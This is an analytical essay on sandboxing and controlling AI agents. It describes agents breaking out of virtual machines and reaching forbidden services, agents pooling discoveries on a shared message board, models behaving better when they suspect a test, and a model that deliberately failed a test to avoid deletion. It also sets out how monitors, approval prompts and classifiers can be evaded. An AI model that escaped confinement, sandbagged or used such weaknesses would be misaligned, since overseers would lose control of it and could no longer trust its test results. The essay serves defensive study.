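In September, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to a test of virtual machines, programs that imitate a whole computer and are often used to build sandboxes. The tester set an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to break out of a standard virtual machine, and it succeeded often enough to remove "all doubt". The tester blamed the machine's large attack surface, meaning all the parts that a hostile program can reach. Even a feature as harmless as a display enlarges that surface.

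A reader of Schneier's article posted another part of the test below it. The tester had also tried Firecracker, a virtual machine that leaves out most features for security. The agent froze the computer but did not escape, although the tester thought it might have with more time. This is one informal test, but it supports economy of mechanism, a principle Smith found in 2012 to be in decline. It also shows that "sandbox" is too broad a term for a useful argument about whether sandboxes work.

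Green accepts much of the security specialists' complaint. He thinks AI companies have done containment so badly that nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame. He adds that OpenAI had another breakout in September, after months of attention to the problem, and paused training of its latest internal model. But he does not think better sandboxes would be enough. A useful agent needs information and tools, so he compares the sandbox to a prison with perfect walls and an open front gate, where security depends on inspecting everything that passes through.

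People cannot read that much traffic, so Green expects companies to use a cheaper and less capable model as the warden. They would then have to trust the warden, which brings back the problem the sandbox was supposed to avoid. In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to help review the agents' transcripts, and it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. Green mentions this as a warning sign.

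Green is right about the gate, but some gates need no intelligent warden. Ordinary software can enforce the payroll agent's limits on fetching packages. A warden has to understand the traffic only where simple software cannot distinguish harmless messages from harmful ones. The amount of such traffic depends on the job, and may be small for a payroll agent and very large for an agent that does research across the internet.

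Such control is hardest in research. Green quotes an anonymous engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who describes thousands of researchers building and changing test environments. Each change can undermine an assumption that the security depends on. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, but an analysis is of limited use if the system changes before the analysis is finished.

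Green worries most about agents that never leave their sandboxes. In the Hugging Face incident, agents accepted instructions from other agents without knowing whether those agents had any authority. If personal assistants behave the same way, a malicious message could get one assistant to email it to the next, with each assistant using permissions its owner had given it. Stronger sandboxes would not stop this, although the information-flow rules for agents might limit what such a message could make them do.

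### When the prisoner can search for flaws

Saltzer and Schroeder had reservations about judging security by work factor, the effort an attack takes, because nobody could estimate how long it would take to find a programming mistake. OpenAI's agents found several previously unreported flaws in software that other companies also used. Sandbox designers can no longer rely on a shortage of people with the skill and patience to look for such flaws.

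The company running the sandbox has one unusual advantage, because it supplies the attacker's resources. Unlike a bank facing a burglar, it can decide how long the agent runs, and it can erase everything the agent has done before the next run starts.

A simple example shows how much this could help. Suppose an agent must get through two barriers, one after the other, and finding a way through each takes 100 hours of searching on average. If the agent can keep its progress, it will need 200 hours on average. Now suppose the company ends each run after 10 hours and erases everything. If a discovery is equally likely at any moment, the chance that one run gets through both barriers is

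1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.0047,

where e ≈ 2.718. An escape would then take about 214 runs, or roughly 2,100 hours. The barriers are the same as before, but they last more than ten times as long. The drawback is that an agent restarted every 10 hours cannot do work that takes a week.

OpenAI's own agents got past controls one at a time over several days, keeping what they gained from each. OpenAI argues for several independent controls because agents would have to defeat all of them "simultaneously", but adding barriers helps much less when agents can accumulate progress in this way.

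A shared message board also defeats the erasing, because an agent can leave its discoveries there before its run ends. If 100 agents could divide the original 200 hours of searching perfectly, they would finish in two hours. Real agents duplicate each other's work, but Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Least common mechanism therefore keeps the work factor from falling sharply, in addition to preventing leaks between agents.

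Training can also preserve an agent's discoveries after its sandbox is erased. If the agent is rewarded for getting around a barrier, the model's weights may retain what it learned. A company that relies on short runs for protection would have to keep successful escapes out of the training data.

### Making the defence testable

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against the sceptics that OpenAI's failures show that the company had not applied the principles to shared services and indirect routes, not that containment is ineffective. The paper concedes that applying them there is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

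The reply fits the facts, but as it stands an escape could hardly refute it. Whenever an agent reaches something the policy forbids, its defenders can say that mediation was incomplete, or, if the guard examined the request and wrongly approved it, that the trusted computing base was faulty. They could give this diagnosis after every failure without learning whether anyone can build a system that meets the requirements.

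The principle of least common mechanism yields a more useful prediction because people can check it in advance. An engineer with a diagram of OpenAI's sandboxes could have seen in April that they all used one service, and predicted that agents might communicate through it. A developer could test the principle by giving the same agents the same tasks twice, once with a shared package service and once with separate copies. If the agents with separate copies found other ways to communicate just as quickly, separating the service would be worth little.

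Testing the whole defence would take more preparation. The developer would have to write down its policy, every service the agents can reach and every point that checks a request. Outside specialists would then confirm that the system matches the description before any agent tries to escape. During the test, the agents would need to be given plenty of time and a strong incentive to escape.

If an agent escaped through a service missing from the description, the defenders could fairly blame the implementation. If it escaped through a part that the specialists had approved, that would suggest a more serious problem, that competent people cannot yet apply the principles well enough. The test should also measure how much useful work the agents complete, since a sandbox that holds only by preventing useful work would support Green's side of the argument.

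Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a result that favours the defenders. The company searched recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox tools and found no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, although models did exploit configuration errors. The search relied on automated monitors, which may have missed something, and it did not test any particular principle.

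How hard the models were trying also matters. At OpenAI, unsolved tasks were 47 times as likely as solved ones to appear on the agents' message board. A sandbox tested only with solvable tasks might therefore look secure because few agents had reason to attack it.

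## What developers changed in 2026, and what tests can show

AI developers began redesigning their sandboxes before the summer's escapes made the work urgent. In May, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) described how the company limits the damage its agents can do. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May, Claude routinely had that access, and Anthropic's programmers were more productive as a result.

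### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic divides the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with each new ability and permission. If every failure did the worst damage possible, then

expected loss per task = chance of failure × worst damage.

Suppose better training cuts the payroll agent's failures from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The company trusts it more and grants new permissions, which raise the worst damage from $10,000 to $1 million. The expected loss per task then rises from $10 to $100, even though the agent fails a tenth as often. A limit on damage also helps when the company has misjudged how likely a failure is, as it easily could with a model that hides its aims.

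Anthropic limits the damage differently in each of its three main products:

- The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers in a temporary container that lasts for one session. This applies least common mechanism, because one session leaves nothing behind for the next. The price is that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot use the files on a customer's computer.
- Claude Code, a coding agent, works on the programmer's own machine. It may write only inside its workspace and has no network access by default, which applies fail-safe defaults. Programmers have to judge its requests for anything more.
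- Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can see only the folders its user has chosen, while passwords stay outside. This is least privilege. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was useless whenever the machine failed to start.

Anthropic solved Cowork's problem by moving the program that runs the agent out of the virtual machine and leaving only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal. That is plausible, but the company now has to trust more software, because the virtual machine no longer confines that program.

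The standard components held up in all three products, and the parts that failed were ones Anthropic had built. Cowork's network guard, for example, allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product needs it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could therefore get Claude to upload a user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function available there, and the guard now also checks whose account a request uses. The payroll company's proxy specification has the same weakness because it covers only the address and length of each request.

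### Changes after the escapes

OpenAI and Anthropic described further measures in August, and the UK's AISI did so in October, in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Most of the companies' measures match principles from the 1975 list:

- Least privilege: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* bans high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and allows only a service that supplies stored copies. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights. Agents lose live web pages, and staff probably have to request access more often.
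- Fail-safe defaults: Anthropic's computing clusters block outgoing traffic unless a rule permits it. OpenAI treats severe alarms in a similar way. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so some false alarms will interrupt expensive experiments.
- Least common mechanism: OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can reach, and Anthropic has retired some shared internal services. Separate services take more work to maintain.
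- Compromise recording: OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. This takes significantly more computing power.

OpenAI's new design assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine, perhaps through an unknown flaw. It therefore restricts network access at two separate layers, one around each sandbox and one around the cluster. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

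These changes delayed other work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic started its main security effort in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations and couldn't resume most of its work until around the start of October.

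OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would perform in the next incident, because OpenAI improved them using lessons from this one. The September breakout, which happened after the new measures, was of a different kind. According to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, an agent contacted an outside chatbot through a service meant only for looking up internet addresses.

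Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, recommends combining deterministic and probabilistic controls. Deterministic controls, such as network rules, apply regardless of what the agent says. Probabilistic controls, such as attack classifiers, sometimes miss attacks but interfere less with the agent's work. The brief also repeats a popular rule of thumb that no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders all at once.

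That rule suits attacks by outsiders. A scheming model doesn't need a stranger's instructions to leak private data, only access to the data and a way to send it out. A company that distrusts its model should therefore avoid giving an agent both, even if everything the agent reads is harmless.

The brief also discusses granting each permission only for the task that needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards. This would suit the payroll agent's occasional jobs, but it is awkward for recurring ones. In the brief's example, an assistant that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day would have to ask for permission again each time.

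### Clicking yes

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because a careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Stronger evidence is that users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. To measure how much protection the requests still provided, Anthropic would have to plant harmful ones and count how many of them users approved.

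The principle of psychological acceptability depends on good habits, but approval requests get users into the habit of clicking yes. Anthropic's sandbox helped by removing 84% of the requests. Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which they can do only if they notice the problem.

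Anthropic has since given many of these decisions to a classifier, in a feature called auto mode. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager ones, meaning actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent issues 10,000 commands and 100 are overeager, auto mode will block about 83 of those and let 17 through, while also blocking about 40 harmless ones. A hostile model could get more through by choosing actions the classifier tends to miss, so Anthropic recommends auto mode only as one layer inside a sandbox.

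Approval also fails if the attacker has fooled the approver. In an exercise in February, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out a file of passwords. When Anthropic repeated the instructions 25 times, Claude complied 24 times. The instructions came from a legitimate user, so they did not look suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have helped.

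The Frontier Model Forum warns that some kinds of approval may create an "illusion of oversight", especially when several agents work in parallel. The payroll company could get better oversight by asking for fewer approvals. A clerk who compares the old and new wages once before each payday is more likely to read what they approve than someone who receives 50 technical requests a night.

### A boundary that faces both ways

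Anthropic wrote in August that the theft of its weights was no longer the only danger, because its own models might hack their way out and outsiders might use models to attack it. Some measures help against more than one of these dangers. For example, removing an account that can read the weights denies that access both to a thief who has stolen its password and to an agent that runs under it.

A limit on outgoing data also applies regardless of who is sending it. If the servers that store a terabyte of weights can send out only a gigabyte a day, copying the weights takes 1,000 days. The limit is much harder to apply where the model is in use, because a service that sends a billion 4-kilobyte answers a day legitimately sends out four terabytes.

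Other measures protect one side of the boundary but weaken protection on the other. Cowork's virtual machine confines the agent, but it also keeps out the security software that companies install to monitor their computers. That software therefore couldn't observe the agent or an intruder inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve a log afterwards, but this doesn't replace live monitoring.

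Inspection creates a similar conflict. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, because a deceptive model could recognise a test and appear harmless during it. But each evaluator with that access is another person a thief could bribe or impersonate. A developer could reduce this risk by letting evaluators run their analyses inside the boundary and take out only short results.

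OpenAI and Anthropic also use their own models to search their sandboxes for weaknesses. This should make it harder for outsiders to break in, because the companies can fix the flaws first. But if the model is scheming, the search gives it a chance to study the sandbox that confines it, and it may not report everything it finds.

### What the payroll company could claim

A developer can argue that its agents are safe based on the model's goals and abilities, or on what it can access. Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, relied partly on the first kind of argument. The company did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. Those beliefs would be wrong if the model were scheming. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets a stricter standard for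 test environments, which must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

The payroll company could try to meet that standard with a conditional claim:

Whatever the model intends, the payroll agent cannot reach the company's bank account, provided that

1. no password or key for the bank is anywhere the agent can read it;
2. no route out of the sandbox, direct or through another service, leads to the bank;
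3. the sandbox and the network guard work correctly, and the agent cannot change them;
4. code the agent has written never runs with access to the bank;
5. nobody gives the agent access or passes its messages to the bank.

None of these conditions concerns the model's aims. The fourth is easy to overlook, because the agent's edits eventually become part of the live payroll program. If that program paid wages itself, the agent's code would reach the bank even though the agent never left its sandbox. To prevent this, the company could limit the payroll program to producing a list of payments and use a separate program, which the agent cannot edit, to send the list to the bank.

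| Condition | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No bank passwords | A search of everything the agent can read, before each run | Staff may later leave a password in code or a log |
| No route to the bank | A complete diagram of services, and attempted connections before each run | OpenAI's package service forwarded forbidden requests |
| Sandbox and guard work | Well-tested standard parts, serious escape attempts, proofs for small parts | A model has broken out of a standard virtual machine |
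| Agent's code has no access | Separate accounts and machines for payroll and payments | Someone may connect them to save time |
| Nobody helps the agent | Planted requests that staff should refuse | People approve requests out of habit |

The claim can fail only if at least one condition fails. If pᵢ is the chance that condition i fails, then

P(claim fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅,

even if the failures are correlated. With a 1% chance for each, the total is at most 5%. If the chance that somebody helps the agent is 20% and the others stay at 1%, the limit is 24%, and halving the other four would lower it only to 22%. The company should therefore work on the weakest condition first. It also has to estimate each chance for an agent that is looking for the failure, which can be much higher than the chance of an accident.

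Some of the evidence is easy to collect. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, recommends automatically checking, before every run, that the sandbox enforces its rules. Such a check could have caught the configuration error that left Claude online during tests supposed to be offline, but it would not find a flaw nobody thought to test for.

CoSAI also explains why the claim would need rewriting if the agent got limited access to payments. In Australia, a customer's agent with permission to use a gym's booking system cancelled a stranger's reservation. The system checked which function the agent called, but not whose reservation it cancelled. For the payroll agent, complete mediation would have to include checking whose account a request concerns and how much money it could move. Even then, the claim would not cover a dishonest overtime edit, which changes the list of payments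 without accessing the bank.

Outsiders rarely have enough access to check such conditions at an AI company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR in October. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Reviewers who see only a company's own account can check its reasoning, but they can't test whether the company's network guard works.

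### 3.1% and 96%

Behavioural tests measure how often a model misbehaves when it gets the chance. In one such test in November, Anthropic's new Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

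To test this kind of behaviour, Anthropic uses an evaluation called Siren, which gives models routine tasks in flawed sandboxes and puts something useful outside them (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). According to a Chinese news report, Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a stronger outer sandbox (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

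The result depends on what the test counts. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models misused outside resources in 0.6% to 1.6% of Siren's scenarios, but they reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32%. The payroll company's claim is about what the agent can reach, so the higher figures matter more. At a rate of 21%, an agent that met 20 independent temptations of this kind would have a 99% chance of reaching outside, or trying to, at least once. Agents in real sandboxes probably meet such temptations less often, and Anthropic cautions that these are not real-world rates.

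Siren also found that describing the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions made the model reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. Developers should do this in any case, since it barely reduces the model's usefulness. But it works only if the model follows the rules, so it cannot support a claim that is meant to hold whatever the model intends.

The newer models may also have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

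Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, r the misbehaviour rate over all scenarios, and u the rate when it suspects nothing. If the model behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, all the misbehaviour would come from the remaining scenarios. So

u ≤ r / (1 − a).

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible rate when it does not, if the overall rate is 3.1% |
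|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 77.5% |

The 77.5% is a limit, not an estimate. The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is. It may also suspect a test during real work. Still, the good result rules out almost no behaviour by a model that believes it is unobserved.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that suspicion of being tested changes what the model does. It judged that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts in an audit of Mythos 5.2, and in 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the models look better or worse, or by how much. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness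 is Becoming a Problem*, found that removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Those were older models, but developers should worry about an effect in this direction because it would make a model look safer in tests than it is.

Testers might examine only the scenarios in which the model did not suspect a test. If it suspected one in 96% of Siren's 1,700 scenarios, 68 would be left. Even if the model never misbehaved in those 68, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its misbehaviour rate was below about 4.3%. They also could not rely on the model to tell them which scenarios to keep. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

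Real use reveals some behaviour that tests miss. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic had begun using the model internally under monitoring, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. IST concludes that tests before release are still necessary but cannot be the main basis for control.

Bad test results are more informative than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By that standard, the 39% for Mythos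 5 is a stronger reason to distrust it than the 3.1% for its successor is to trust the newer model.

The payroll company's claim needs a different kind of test, in which testers tell a model to break out of the sandbox and see whether it can. Anthropic asks its partners to run such a test before each evaluation, using the model they are about to evaluate, under close supervision and without internet access. An escape would disprove the third condition. A failure to escape is good evidence only if the model did its best, and IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. The company should therefore also have human specialists and models from other developers attack the sandbox.
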